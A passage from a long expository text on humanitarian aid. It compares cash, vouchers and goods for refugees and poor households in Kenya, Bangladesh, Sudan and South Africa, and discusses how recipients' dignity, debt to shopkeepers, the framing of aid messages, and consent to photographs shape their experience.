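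These results come from conference slides and depend on the camps that switched early being similar to the others. For many families, the vouchers were also worth more per person than the rations, but the gap in spending remained when Carli and colleagues looked only at ration households whose food was worth as much per person as the voucher. WFP discourages resale in Kenya, as the officials in Rwamwanja did. Carli and colleagues think a resale ban in the Rohingya camps would not have led anyone to eat more.

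Vouchers can also be much less convenient than the Rohingya ones. Innocent Tshilombo came to Kenya from the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2009 and spent most of the next decade in Kakuma, a large refugee camp in the north-west. In *Being on the receiving end*, he writes that WFP replaced part of the ration with a mobile phone voucher called Bamba Chakula, Swahili for "get your food". WFP meant it for fresh food such as milk and vegetables. To qualify, people still had to collect the rest of their ration, which took two to four hours. There they faced security staff who were sometimes brutal and let their own friends and relatives go first. Anyone who stayed away to avoid the staff lost the voucher too.

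Only a few shops accepted Bamba Chakula vouchers, and people had less than a week to spend the money before it disappeared. If they needed something the voucher did not cover, a trader might give them as little as 60% of the voucher's value. Tshilombo, who later studied cash aid as part of a master's degree, experienced the voucher as a restriction on top of Kenya's limits on what refugees may earn. He asks readers whether they would want other people deciding what they eat and how they spend their money.

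Suppose a family with a food voucher needs 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about US$10) for firewood and medicine. It has to buy food with the voucher and resell it. In Kalobeyei, a newer settlement near Kakuma, refugees typically paid shops 49 shillings for a kilo of maize and could resell it for 40 (Sterck, Rodgers and colleagues, 2020, *Cash Transfer Models and Debt in the Kalobeyei Settlement*). To raise 1,000 shillings, the family must spend 1,225 shillings of its voucher on 25 kg of maize and sell it all.

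If food costs *b* in the shop and resells for *s*, a family has to spend *C* × *b*/*s* of its voucher to raise *C* in cash. At the other rates refugees reported, raising the same 1,000 shillings would use up a larger or smaller amount of the voucher.

| How the family gets 1,000 shillings | Voucher money used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Resells food at the Rohingya camps' rate for rice (28 for every 31) | 1,107 | 107 |
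| Resells maize at Kalobeyei prices (40 for every 49) | 1,225 | 225 |
| Trades the voucher at Kakuma's worst rate (60 for every 100) | 1,667 | 667 |
| Receives cash in the first place | 1,000 | 0 |

A family of five in Kalobeyei received 7,000 shillings a month, so losing 225 shillings meant losing about one day's food. Barter could be worse, as when a kilo of maize that cost 49 shillings was traded for three small bunches of greens worth 30.

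### Unrestricted money in Kalobeyei

WFP wanted Bamba Chakula to be as close to cash as possible, but the Kenyan authorities imposed legal restrictions because they feared that money for refugees might end up financing terrorism. Tshilombo was therefore right to connect the voucher with the country's other limits on refugees.

In mid-2019, WFP lifted the restrictions for about 1,050 households in the southern part of one Kalobeyei village. It paid them through a bank account with a card, and they could spend the money anywhere, on anything. The northern part of the village kept Bamba Chakula, which in Kalobeyei covered most food but no alcohol, tobacco or household goods. Both groups still received 1,400 shillings per person a month.

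Sterck and colleagues interviewed 896 South Sudanese households in the village that October and November. Whether a family got unrestricted money depended on which part of the village it lived in. This was not randomly assigned, but it was probably close to chance because refugees had settled in the two parts at about the same time. The two groups had similar backgrounds, and the researchers also adjusted for 44 characteristics such as education, work and illness.

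Households with unrestricted money were 8 percentage points less likely to have resold food in the past month. They owned slightly more, roughly one extra chair each, which is not trivial when 31% of all the households owned no furniture or appliances. They were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, by 14% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), though life satisfaction is not the same as feeling respected. They ate slightly more calories, but their diets were no more varied and they were not clearly less likely to go hungry.

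They were also 8 percentage points more likely to have bought alcohol in the past week and 4 points more likely to have bought tobacco, which is what supporters of restrictions fear. Sterck and colleagues call this worrying but limited, since it concerned 14% of households and 3.7% of their budgets. Disagreements at home did not become noticeably more common.

Most recipients saw little difference between unrestricted money and the Bamba Chakula voucher it replaced. Among households with unrestricted money, 59% thought the two systems were the same, 39% preferred the unrestricted money, and 1% preferred the voucher. In the same group, 61% still resold food. A woman named Anne said "It is the same money" and asked why the UN had replaced Bamba Chakula at all.

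### The shopkeeper with the card

For most families it really was the same money, because a shopkeeper had the card. About 89% of households owed money to food shops, on average 15,313 shillings, more than two months of aid for a family of five. Of those in debt, 97% had given the shopkeeper their bank card or voucher SIM card, along with the PIN, as security. When the money arrived, the shopkeeper withdrew it and the family took food. As a result, 89% of the households with unrestricted money had never withdrawn any cash.

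After WFP gave up control over what these families bought, shopkeepers took control. A woman who still used the voucher said she did not know how much money was on it or how much she owed. Households in debt paid about 5% more for maize because they could not shop elsewhere. One man, who compared his situation to prison, said his shopkeeper sometimes gave him rotten fish and beans. A woman who could not pay to have her maize ground said the mill owner had suggested sex instead.

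Yet only 5% of households wanted to go back to food rations. Shopkeepers will lend against a card that receives money every month, but a family on rations has nothing comparable to pledge. Asked about rations, one woman replied, "if the food gets finished in the house, where will you go?" Shopkeepers, some of them refugees and neighbours, also often felt they could not turn hungry people away. Credit matters a great deal because only 5.9% of adults have paid work and thieves had robbed almost half of households in the past year. It also helps when aid comes late. Refugees expected their money on the 10th of each month, but about 30% of payments came after the 15th.

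Sterck and colleagues attribute the limited effect of unrestricted money to debt, but debt can't be the whole explanation. Among debt-free households with bank cards, 56% had still left the card with a shopkeeper. Of the households that had never withdrawn cash, 90% were in debt, compared with 89% of everyone surveyed. Some families without debts may have expected to need credit soon. Others may have kept up a habit from the voucher years, since the switch from vouchers was only a few months old.

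Paying on time would remove one reason to borrow. Paying off the debts would get the cards back for a while, but a family with no income would probably borrow again by the time the next hospital bill came.

### Who prefers goods, and why

Aid workers often say that recipients prefer cash, and in some places nearly all do. Of 38 Syrians the Humanitarian Policy Group's researchers asked in Lebanon, 37 preferred it. But Rohingya who had lived in Bangladesh for many years preferred goods because they found them more reliable, and displaced Filipinos wanted building materials because officials might steal cash. The Filipinos' preference reflected their distrust of officials as much as their housing needs, so if they had trusted the people handling the money, they might have asked for cash and bought the same materials.

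*Intrahousehold Preferences for Humanitarian Assistance* (Abushama, Nigus and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey of husbands and wives in 1,275 displaced households in eastern Sudan, carried out between July and September 2025. Researchers asked each spouse separately about cash, goods and a mix of the two. All the households were receiving WFP aid, but the sample is not strictly representative even of WFP recipients because the lists of recipients were incomplete.

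| Who answered | Cash | Goods | A mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| Wives | 49% | 26% | 25% |
| Husbands | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Wives in Gedaref state | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| Husbands in Gedaref state | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| Wives in Blue Nile state | 46% | 27% | 26% |
| Husbands in Blue Nile state | 43% | 26% | 31% |

Cash was the most common choice, but about half of the respondents favoured goods or a mix. When a second question left out the mix, nearly 60% chose cash in hand and another 12% chose digital cash, while the share choosing goods barely changed. Most people who had favoured a mix therefore seem to have preferred cash when they had to pick one. Between a fifth and a quarter of respondents firmly preferred goods, women more often than men.

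About two-thirds of those who wanted cash gave freedom of choice as their reason. Nearly half of those who wanted goods said that food in the market was expensive. High prices can make goods preferable because the amount of cash is usually fixed, so a family that receives it bears the risk of further increases. In Kalobeyei, 1,400 shillings bought 28.6 kg of maize at 49 shillings a kilo. If the price rose by a quarter, the same money would buy 22.9 kg, while a 28.6 kg ration would stay the same. WFP had set the 1,400 shillings in 2016 to match the food ration in Kakuma. Three years later, a Burundian woman there wanted to ask the agencies, "But are you sure the price is still the same today?"

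Among people in Sudan who wanted goods, 21% of wives and 11% of husbands said they had trouble getting to a market. Some people also wanted to keep control of the aid within the family, but they disagreed about which form would do that. Cash is easier than a sack of sorghum for a husband to spend on himself, but it is also easier for a wife to hide. Control was a reason for 18% of wives and 21% of husbands who preferred goods, and for about 12% of both wives and husbands who preferred cash.

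Abushama and colleagues think control within the household explains much of the difference between women and men. Among wives who said they decided alone how to use the aid, 56% preferred cash, compared with 49% of those whose husbands decided. Comparing spouses in the same household, the study puts this fall at 16 percentage points, but its own estimates imply only about 7 for wives. The 16 points also include husbands being somewhat keener on cash when their wives decided. Control probably matters, but less simply than the study suggests, since wives who shared the decision with their husbands were the least keen on cash, at 46%.

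There may also be something uncomfortable about accepting money, since in one experiment people accepted charity food more readily than charity money.

Most people seem to want cash, as the Syrians did, when they can reach a market, prices stay affordable, and officials, relatives or shopkeepers don't take the money. Where these conditions are missing, a preference for goods is usually a sensible judgement about the place, and little evidence of whether people value choice. Preferences also differ within households. In Gedaref, three-quarters of husbands chose cash, but nearly a third of wives wanted goods, which an agency that asked only husbands would have missed.

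An agency could let each person choose the form of aid instead of guessing what they prefer. That would cost more to run, so it matters whether people who get the form they prefer end up better off.

### Chicks or cash in Kenya

Shapiro (2019), in *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness*, tested this among poor people in Makueni, a rural county in Kenya. In August and September 2016, interviewers surveyed 3,008 adults who had little land and lived in houses made at least partly of mud, wood or local stone. Participants did not have to be displaced people. The interviewers described several farming programmes and asked each person how much cash would leave them as well off as each programme would.

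| Programme | What it cost per person | Median value people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Six sessions of farm training | 1,500 shillings (about $15) | 10,000 shillings |
| Maize seed and fertiliser | 3,700 shillings (about $35) | 10,000 shillings |
| Cabbage seed and fertiliser | 7,600 shillings (about $75) | 10,000 shillings |
| 25 month-old chicks and some feed | 12,000 shillings (about $120) | 20,000 shillings |

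Shapiro then randomly assigned each person to receive either one of the programmes or its cost in cash, sent by mobile phone. About six months later, around harvest time, interviewers found 2,887 of them again. They measured what people consumed and owned, whether they had enough to eat, and their psychological wellbeing. They also asked 14 questions about autonomy, dignity and how the organisation had treated them, and Shapiro combined the answers into an index.

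For example, if a woman said the chicks were worth 20,000 shillings to her, she valued them more than the cash on offer, which was the 12,000 shillings they cost. Shapiro counted her as having got the option she valued more if she was randomly assigned the chicks, but not if she was assigned the cash. If a man valued the chicks at 8,000 shillings, Shapiro counted him as having got the option he valued more only if he was assigned the cash.

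People who got the option they valued more did no better on any of the five measures. Their autonomy scores initially appeared lower, but no clear difference remained once Shapiro accounted for whether they had received a programme. Most people had put high values on the programmes, so 79% of those who got the option they valued more had received one, and programme recipients scored lower on autonomy regardless of what they had said beforehand. Valuing a programme more highly also made little difference to its effect on consumption, which was only about 13 shillings (13 US cents) a month greater for someone who valued it at 6.5 times its cost than for someone who valued it at 1.25 times.

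Cash and programmes also led to similar consumption, food security, assets and psychological wellbeing. The exception was the autonomy index, on which cash recipients scored 0.13 standard deviations higher. The difference is reliable but small. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen cash recipient would outscore a randomly chosen programme recipient about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the form of aid made no difference.

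The individual questions are more revealing than the index.

| Statement | Cash recipients, compared with programme recipients |
|---|---|
| The aid was tailored to solve my problems | Agreed more |
| The organisation treated me as an individual | Agreed more |
| The organisation treated me with contempt | Agreed less |
| I could ask the organisation for what I needed | Agreed less |
| NGOs trust the people they seek to help | Agreed slightly more (weaker evidence) |
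| The organisation tried to persuade me to make a particular decision | Agreed slightly less (weaker evidence) |
| The organisation treated me as an equal | No clear difference |
| The organisation made me feel in control of my life | No clear difference |
| I make the important decisions in my life myself | No clear difference |
| Other people and organisations enable me to live with dignity | No clear difference |

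Cash improved people's opinion of the organisation, but it did not make them feel more in control of their lives or more able to live with dignity. They thought the organisation had treated them as individuals and suited the aid to their problems, although it had sent a standard amount to everyone in their group.

Shapiro concludes that the freedom to choose is valuable to recipients even when it leaves them no richer. In the trial, recipients and professionals did about equally well, which gives little support to aid workers' usual argument for choice, that people know what they need and will spend the money better than an agency would. The result fits better with the idea that people see being free to spend money how they like as a sign of trust. If so, an agency that correctly guessed what everyone wanted and delivered it would still lose some of the benefit, because it would have made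 the choices for them.

But the trial assigned people to cash or a programme at random, so nobody chose between them. To test the effect of choice, researchers would let one group pick and give matched people in a second group the same things without asking. They could then see whether picking the chicks feels better than just getting them.

Another, simpler explanation for cash recipients' better opinion of the organisation is that they rarely met its staff, and so had fewer occasions to feel their contempt. Cash recipients got a phone call and a transfer, while people in the programmes had to attend training or collect their supplies, and those with chicks had to build a coop and receive visits from advisers. Cash recipients also had fewer chances to ask for help, which would explain the one question on which they clearly gave the less favourable answer.

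The valuations are weak evidence of what people wanted. Half of them valued the training, which cost 1,500 shillings, at 10,000 or more, but nobody had to turn down 10,000 shillings to get it. They may have hoped a high figure would get them the programme, or been polite about something the interviewer had just described. If many would have taken 1,500 shillings over the training, Shapiro put them in the wrong group, which could have hidden a benefit of getting the preferred option. He replies that the errors would have to be severe to hide a large benefit, and that agencies would have to work with people's stated values anyway. His reply is a good argument against using such questions to allocate aid, but it is less persuasive against offering people a real choice, which would show their preferences without a valuation.

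The transfers were also small and came only once. No group went without aid, so the similar results could mean that cash and programmes both helped or that neither did much. A bad choice by the agency does little harm when the aid is worth $15, or even $120, and the recipient already has a home and some land. The refugees in Kalobeyei had far more at stake, because aid was the only income most of them had.

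## What the giver and the message convey

In Shapiro's trial in rural Kenya, people who got cash were no better off afterwards than people who got chicks or fertiliser, but they had a slightly better opinion of the organisation that provided the aid. Recipients evidently judge how useful aid is and also draw conclusions about what the giver thinks of them.

A reader who grew up in a slum commented on FinDev Gateway's *Beyond “The Poor”* (2024), a blog post about the language of aid. The reader described an organisation that brought shoes and called them help for the poor. The people it had in mind turned them down. "We didn't think we qualified," the reader wrote. Respect was one of the two main things that displaced people in six countries meant by dignity, so an offer that sounds like pity may hurt someone who badly needs it.

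Researchers have used experiments to test whether people feel differently about receiving food and money, and whether the words that come with the money matter. Most of the evidence on whether it matters who gives the aid comes from interviews and fieldwork.

### Food or money in Kibera

Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024), in *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, asked whether hungry people are more willing to accept food or money from a charity. With the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, they recruited 500 people in Kibera, a low-income settlement in the city. Participants earned about 300 shillings a day on average, and just over half said they had had to go a whole day without food.

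The researchers randomly offered half of them maize flour, sugar and cooking oil worth 600 shillings (about $5), and the other half 600 shillings to buy food. Nobody knew about the other offer, and nobody learned what the aid was worth until the day they collected it. To accept, people had to text back "I want food" or "I want money for food". Of those offered food, 96% accepted, as did 94% of those offered money.

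Over the Friday and Saturday, 219 of 250 people (87.6%) picked up their food, but 199 of 250 (79.6%) picked up their money. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap of 8 percentage points, but with samples this small the true gap could be from about 1.5 to 14.5 points.

The following week, interviewers phoned people and asked for the first ten words that described how the offer had made them feel about themselves. Of those offered food, 59% gave at least one word such as "loved", "respected" or "supported", compared with 49% of those offered money. (The working paper prints the first figure as 56.2%, but 141 of 238 people is 59.2%.) Only six people offered money and one person offered food used a word for shame or embarrassment. The interviewers worked for the organisation that had provided the aid, so Kassirer and colleagues suspect that people held back anything negative.

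### Why money might embarrass people

Kassirer and colleagues explain the result with a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who distinguishes a few basic kinds of human relationship. In one kind, communal sharing, people give when someone is in need and nobody keeps accounts, as at a family meal. In another, market pricing, people expect a return in proportion to what they give, as in a shop. People usually associate food with communal sharing and money with market pricing. Someone offered groceries by a charity may therefore feel cared for and part of the group, while someone offered money may feel that they ought to give something in return and be ashamed that they have nothing to give.

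To test the steps in this explanation, the researchers ran four online experiments with 2,610 people in the United States. Participants imagined that the pandemic had left them short of money and at risk of going hungry. They then read that an organisation was giving away groceries or money, and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to accept. In the first three experiments, they rated food between 0.44 and 0.84 points higher than money. People who imagined receiving food felt slightly more that they belonged, and slightly less like "a poor person", than people who imagined receiving money.

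The offers in these experiments were hypothetical, and only 17% to 33% of each sample had been through something similar, so most people were guessing how they would feel. According to the *Is In kind Kinder Than Cash Online Supplement*, at least some of them read about an unusual sort of charity, a volunteer-run mutual aid network set up "to help our neighbors in need". An offer of money from neighbours may be more awkward than one from an aid agency.

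Offering money instead of groceries also caused only a small shift from sharing to market. In a pilot study, people rated their imagined relationship with the charity from 1 (only sharing) to 7 (only market). They averaged 2.54 when it offered groceries and 2.84 when it offered money. People who felt more shame were less willing to accept the offer. But the researchers randomised only the offer, so other differences between people who are easily ashamed and those who are not may explain this link.

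The last experiment also varied who was giving.

| Imagined offer | Willingness to accept | Negative feelings, such as shame | Positive feelings, such as being cared for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from a charity | 6.16 | 3.40 | 4.99 |
| Money from a charity | 5.53 | 3.68 | 4.66 |
| Food from the government | 6.03 | 3.50 | 4.37 |
| Money from the government | 6.17 | 2.94 | 4.16 |

When the government was the giver, people were about as willing to take money as food, and money produced the least shame of all four offers. Kassirer and colleagues think this is because people have already given the government something, such as taxes or jury service. People felt they were in more of a market relationship with the government than with the charity, but the researchers think they accepted this because of what they had already contributed.

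Government money also made people feel the least cared for. People can accept what the state owes them without feeling ashamed or especially cared for, which may be why surveys that ask a single question about respect are hard to interpret.

There are simpler explanations than shame for the Kibera result. In an earlier survey of 476 people there, 56% said food aid was more common than cash aid and only 13% said the opposite. An unexpected text offering free money can look more like fraud than an offer of flour does. Because nobody knew the amount, some people may have guessed that the money would not be worth the walk. The experiment can't separate these possibilities from embarrassment, although the difference in positive words gives some support to embarrassment, or at least to a lack of warmth.

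### People still want cash

The overwhelming majority of Syrian refugees in Lebanon told researchers they preferred cash to goods. The Kibera result contradicts this less than it seems to.

Four-fifths of the people offered money collected it, so the finding concerns a minority. It also addresses a different question from the Syrians' comparison of two forms of aid, since nobody in Kibera knew there was anything to compare. A person may be sure that cash would be more useful and still feel worse about taking it.

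Kassirer and colleagues made everyone collect their aid in person to keep the two groups alike, which also removed part of what people like about cash. Agencies in Kenya can send money by phone, as Shapiro's organisation did, so recipients don't have to stand in front of a stranger and ask for it. Kassirer and colleagues point out a bias in the other direction, since food is harder to hide on the way home. They packed it in plain bags, but people probably still knew what was in them.

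The stakes were low, too. Someone who earns 300 shillings a day can give up an unknown sum once to avoid an awkward moment. A refugee family with no other income can't afford to, so even if everyone in a camp collects their cash, that doesn't show they are comfortable with it. Kassirer and colleagues accept that cash may still be the more effective form of aid, and want agencies to find ways to make it less embarrassing.

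### Three messages with the same 400 shillings

Changing how a programme describes recipients is the easiest way to try to make aid more respectful. Of the 30 largest cash programmes in Africa, 97% have mission statements that stress what recipients lack, according to FinDev Gateway. Catherine Thomas, a psychologist, told Stanford News that when she worked in Nairobi, some organisations there described the community as strong and hopeful, and others as "a charity case" (*'Poverty alleviation' and 'needy?'*, 2020).

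In *Toward a science of delivering aid with dignity* (2020), Thomas, Otis and colleagues tested three descriptions of a cash payment on 565 people in Kibera and Kawangware, two low-income settlements in Nairobi. In July 2017 each person received 400 shillings, about two days' wages, by phone. Each heard one of the descriptions, chosen at random, both before and after the money arrived. The trial record, *More Than Money* (Abraham, 2017), gives the full wording.

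| Name of the giver | Purpose of the money | Suggested uses |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty Alleviation Organization | To help "the poor" meet their basic needs | Debts, rent, clothes, food |
| Individual Empowerment Organization | To let people pursue their own goals and become independent | A business, job training, art |
| Community Empowerment Organization | To let people improve their own lives and those of people they care about | Jobs for others, services, teaching |

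Interviewers then asked people about their needs if they had heard the first message, and about their goals if they had not. They measured how capable people felt and how people thought others would see them for taking the money. To test behaviour, they let people choose two of six short videos. Two of the six were lessons in business skills, and the rest were a comedy sketch, a film trailer, football highlights and pranks.

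Compared with the poverty message, both empowerment messages left people more confident in their abilities and more hopeful of moving up in society. Only the community message clearly reduced stigma and led more people to choose the business lessons. Thomas thinks it worked because people in crowded settlements depend on one another. "You can do well only if the people around you also do well," she told Stanford News.

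A hint in the message alone seems unlikely to explain why people chose the business videos. Both empowerment messages mention investing in oneself, which could have suggested that choice, but the individual message also explicitly mentions a business and job training, and it had no clear effect on the choice.

The lack of a neutral message matters more. Everyone who received the 400 shillings also heard a message about it, so the trial can't show whether talk of poverty discouraged people or talk of empowerment encouraged them. Thomas and colleagues treat the poverty message as the default because most large programmes use something like it. That is reasonable for an agency deciding whether to rewrite its leaflet, but the trial doesn't show what happens when an agency hands over the money and says very little.

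The whole study also took place in one sitting, and people may stop thinking about a message within a day. Watching a three-minute lesson on business arithmetic is also very different from starting a business. Jennifer Sheehy-Skeffington, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, praised the study in Robson (2021), *‘You can improve the policy by attending to people’s dignity’*. But she thought an agency would have to convey the same message in everything else it does, including its forms and the attitudes of its staff. A message about empowerment would probably not make people feel empowered if they had to wait six hours in the sun for aid.

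The empowerment messages might also backfire badly in a refugee camp. Telling people that money will help them build a business is encouraging in Nairobi, where they can open one. In Bangladesh, staff already asked Rohingya refugees why they lived on aid, even though the refugees were not allowed to work.

So an agency needs a way to find out which words suit which place. In their second study, Thomas and colleagues asked people who resembled the recipients to predict which message would best motivate their community. In *Graduate Student Nicholas Otis Interviewed by Chazel Hakim*, Otis, who led the research with Thomas, said that 25 such people predicted the effects more accurately than a pilot experiment with just over a hundred participants. The forecasts also ranked the messages more accurately than participants' own ratings.

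Twenty-five guesses could be better than a small experiment because small experiments are very noisy. If 105 people are split evenly among three messages, 35 hear each one. If one message is truly better than another by 0.3 standard deviations, the size of effect the full trial was designed to detect, a pilot that small would still put the two in the wrong order about one time in ten. However, three messages can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess has a one-in-six chance of getting the whole order right. Otis says that forecasts can't replace large trials but may help researchers decide what to include in them.

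The third study suggests that an agency can describe recipients respectfully without putting donors off. In it, 1,400 people in the United States heard about one of the three organisations and said how much of a $100 lottery prize they would give it if they won. They offered about 37% on average, and the message made little difference. The study does not show that appeals to pity fail, because it is easy to be generous with a prize one probably won't win, and a mission statement is milder than a real emergency appeal.

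### Food parcels from neighbours

The giver was a stranger in both sets of experiments, but during South Africa's 2020 lockdown many people got help from someone they knew. President Cyril Ramaphosa had promised relief for those who lost their livelihoods, but in many places the government's food parcels were late or too few, so local people helped.

Ekeland (2021), in *COVID‐19's ambiguous parcel*, describes what followed in a small town in the Eastern Cape that he calls Alexandra. He had been doing fieldwork there since September 2019, mainly in the township whose residents consider themselves Coloured, an apartheid-era category still in use. Most of the people he followed were unemployed or had casual work. He joined the local committee that ended up handing out the food.

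People in Alexandra already depended on small loans from one another, and even close relatives expected to be repaid on time. Warren, who was in his mid-twenties and unemployed, kept on good terms with several lenders so that he would never need one big loan. Owing more than he could repay would have humiliated him in public. Bradley, a former army officer with four children, used to borrow from his married sister. He stopped when he found out that her husband was telling people Bradley lived off the husband's salary, even though Bradley now struggled to pay for food and electricity. Mark preferred loan sharks, who kept his identity card as security but were discreet. During the lockdown, several people feared owing money to a neighbour or relative more than they feared going hungry.

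Nobody talked this way about the South African Social Security Agency, which pays state grants and was supposed to send parcels. People knew they depended on the state, but a grant did not make them feel indebted, and they found the state's procedures tedious but mostly fair. Ekeland attributes this to distance, because an official in a faraway city does not ask what the money was for or gossip about it at the shop.

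In early April, before any official parcels arrived, a local businessman called Bob and a municipal employee took about a dozen small parcels to an informal settlement on the edge of town. They had not told the committee. Ekeland asked one of the recipients, Janine, whether her parcel had been a blessing.

"No, it was humiliating," she said.

Janine felt insulted that anyone thought she could live on so little food, which would barely last a week. She did not know who had sent it, or why her next-door neighbour got nothing. Her own reasons for feeling humiliated were the size of the parcel and the unfairness of giving it only to some, and those could have humiliated her whoever the giver was. Ekeland suggests that people may have feared looking indebted to Bob with no way to return the favour, which is possible, but another of Ekeland's points fits Janine's account better. She and her neighbours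 often went into the township to ask for tiny loans or odd jobs, so they were used to needing help, but they had always started the conversation themselves. This time somebody turned up with a bag, and the visit was over before she understood what had happened.

The Social Security Agency had told the committee to expect 29 parcels, but about 500 people had signed up, so shopkeepers and farmers donated food for more. Community leaders chose the recipients because they knew who was struggling. On 27 April the committee delivered 132 well-filled parcels, following the government's procedure as closely as it could. This didn't help much, because the people delivering the parcels were still the recipients' neighbours.

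### A gift or a rightful share

The committee spoke of the parcels as a gift, but before the parcels arrived, residents had begun to speak of them as something they were owed. The anthropologist James Ferguson uses the term "rightful share" for people's claim to a portion of their nation's accumulated wealth. Someone who accepts a gift may owe the giver thanks, a favour or obedience, but someone who collects a share owes nothing because that part of the wealth was already theirs.

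In Alexandra, residents directed this claim at the town's shops. The owners had recently raised their prices, so residents said they were profiting from the community in a crisis and should give some of the profit back. Immigrants ran all the small township shops, so hostility to them may have been part of the claim. Two women, Mary and Lucy, also took care not to be passive. They stopped Morgan, a committee member, outside a shop and explained their situation so that he could not later say he hadn't known. When they got parcels, they could see them as the result of a conversation between equals.

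Once people in Alexandra had the food, they complained about it, sometimes ridiculed it, and disapproved of anyone who seemed too grateful. Their fear of debt soon disappeared. An aid worker could easily have taken all this for ingratitude, and a survey would have recorded dissatisfied recipients. Courtesy may inflate the scores that aid agencies get, but here people felt pressure to complain, because complaining showed that they were nobody's dependants.

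Rumours spread that the two community leaders who did most of the work had taken food out of the parcels, or had seized the government's parcels and passed them off as their own. Both leaders were exhausted and thought about resigning. When the state's 30 parcels finally arrived in mid-May, many residents could not believe that the government had sent so few, and concluded that someone local had stolen the rest. The state kept its good reputation even though it had delivered less than a quarter as much as the committee.

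The committee's next project, a soup kitchen for children, was received much better. Like earlier kitchens, it served any child who came until the pot was empty. The same neighbours were giving, so local help was not always humiliating. Choosing between households seems to have been a large part of the trouble with the parcels, though another difference is that nobody expects a child to repay a bowl of soup.

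Alexandra is one town, and Ekeland says he can't tell how much his own accounts of the committee's meetings influenced what people thought. But the American experiment supports the same conclusion, as people were least ashamed of money from a government they had paid taxes to. So does older research that Robson describes on two US government programmes. In interviews, people on Temporary Assistance for Needy Families tended to feel hopeless, while those who received the Earned Income Tax Credit were more optimistic and thought they deserved the money. The tax credit goes to people with jobs and comes through the tax office, so its name can't be the only reason for the difference.

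The evidence from Alexandra also raises a problem for Kassirer and colleagues' theory. They expect people to prefer food to money most strongly when the aid comes from their own community, because people associate food with sharing. The parcels in Alexandra were food from the community, yet they caused the same worries about debt that the theory links to money. Food may feel like sharing only where neighbours share without keeping accounts, and in Alexandra they had little to spare and kept careful track of it.

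State aid can also humiliate people. Researchers who collected lockdown diaries in South Africa wrote in Daily Maverick, a news site, about the sign-up sheets, hotlines and messages through which people repeatedly had to prove how poor they were. They called the process dehumanising, and thought that parcels follow "a logic of charity" that better delivery cannot fix. Kassirer and colleagues cite an American study in which wording meant to reduce the stigma of government assistance raised applications by about 40%, so taking it very likely carried some stigma. Ferguson has wondered whether impersonal grants might humiliate men by leaving them with nothing to give in return.

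Refugees have a further difficulty, because they usually paid taxes to the state they fled. A young Syrian in Lebanon got around this by arguing that Syria had once helped to fund the UN. Agencies could make such claims easier by telling people what they are entitled to and for how long. But they would need secure funding, because calling aid a right and then stopping it by text message would probably be worse than calling it a gift.

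### Local and foreign givers

Displaced people in the six-country research cared little whether the organisation that helped them was local or foreign. This seems to conflict with the findings from Alexandra, where people cared very much that the givers were local.

The aid sector uses "local" for any organisation from the country where the crisis is. A Bangladeshi charity is local in that sense, but a Rohingya refugee does not borrow money from its staff or see them at weddings. They are strangers to her, like the Norwegian or American aid workers nearby. Ekeland's committee members, by contrast, lived a few streets away from recipients and would still be there the next year. People in Alexandra feared owing something to a person they would keep meeting, and that fear has little to do with an organisation's nationality.

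People in the six crises complained about some givers, such as foreign staff with expensive cars and local NGOs that favoured their own contacts. They judged givers by their behaviour, and neither local nor foreign staff behaved consistently better.

Donors may have other reasons to fund local groups directly, but the interviews give no reason to think recipients will feel more respected just because the aid carries a different organization's name. Nobody seems to have tested this properly, though it would be easy to do what Thomas and colleagues did and attach different names to the same payment.

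The Kibera theory implies that cash from a foreign charity should embarrass recipients. The closest thing to a test of this outside an experiment is IDinsight's *Dignity and Cash*, a study of the foreign charity GiveDirectly, which makes unconditional payments to South Sudanese refugees in Kiryandongo, a settlement in Uganda, and to Ugandans who live nearby. *Dignity and Cash* drew on 61 interviews and one group discussion with people from both communities. It found that GiveDirectly treated people respectfully and that most people thought the programme fair.

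In interviews by IDinsight, a research organisation, more people leaned towards cash, but some refugees would rather have had goods. One recipient, quoted in IDinsight's *Lessons from an unconditional cash transfer program in a refugee community*, liked being free to do "whatever I feel is needed". IDinsight was itself inclined to favour cash, which a chapter title in its *The Dignity Report* (2022) calls "A More Respectful Way of Doing Aid". The interviews were also part of an evaluation of GiveDirectly's programme, so people may have been polite about the source of their money, though not all their answers were flattering.

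People in Kiryandongo cared most about how the aid reached them. They wanted it to be fair and on time, and they wanted to be kept informed. Their ideas of respect combined good behaviour, regard for a person's status and the respect owed to everyone. Much like the Rohingya, they showed respect to people who showed it to them. IDinsight's *A dignity framework for respectful development*, based on three experiments in Kenya and the United States, argues more broadly that both the content and the delivery of aid often disrespect people, despite what agencies say about dignity.

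Most of the improvements that people in Kiryandongo asked for were explanations. GiveDirectly paid people in batches, and they wanted to know why some had to wait. Ugandans who lived around the settlement especially wanted to know how GiveDirectly had chosen who got the money.

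## Photographs and biometric registration

Adverts and leaflets that raise money for aid usually include a photograph of someone who has received it. Agencies also use biometric registration, in which staff store a measurement of a recipient's body, such as a fingerprint or iris pattern, so that the agency can identify that person by machine later. In both cases, the person who asks for the recipient's permission usually seems to represent the organisation that provides the aid.

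### Why people agree to photographs

In 2014 and 2015, Save the Children had outside researchers ask the people in its photographs and films what they thought of the images. *The People in the Pictures* (Warrington and Crombie, 2017) reports on 39 interviews and 21 focus groups with 202 people in Britain, Jordan, Bangladesh and Niger. Of these, 53 had appeared in the charity's material, 130 were other members of their communities, and 19 were staff. Crombie ran the charity's creative content, and a few participants hoped the interview would bring help, so participants' praise for the charity calls for more caution than their complaints.

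Some people wanted publicity. Syrian refugees in Zaatari camp in Jordan called their pictures a message to the world. Mohamad, who appeared in a series about gardening in the camp, wanted people to see that Syrians could create something beautiful in harsh conditions. In Bangladesh, 18-year-old Selim thought the government would be more likely to support a children's banking project if the BBC covered it.

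Others agreed because they needed help. In Niger, a crew filmed Zara and her sick son after she had taken him to hospital. She was in tears, a crowd was watching, and the crew had to tell her to look at the camera. She signed a paper she could not understand and did not ask what the film was for. "All I wanted was to see that my child got cured," she said. She thought the filming was part of getting him treated, and later credited the crew with saving his life.

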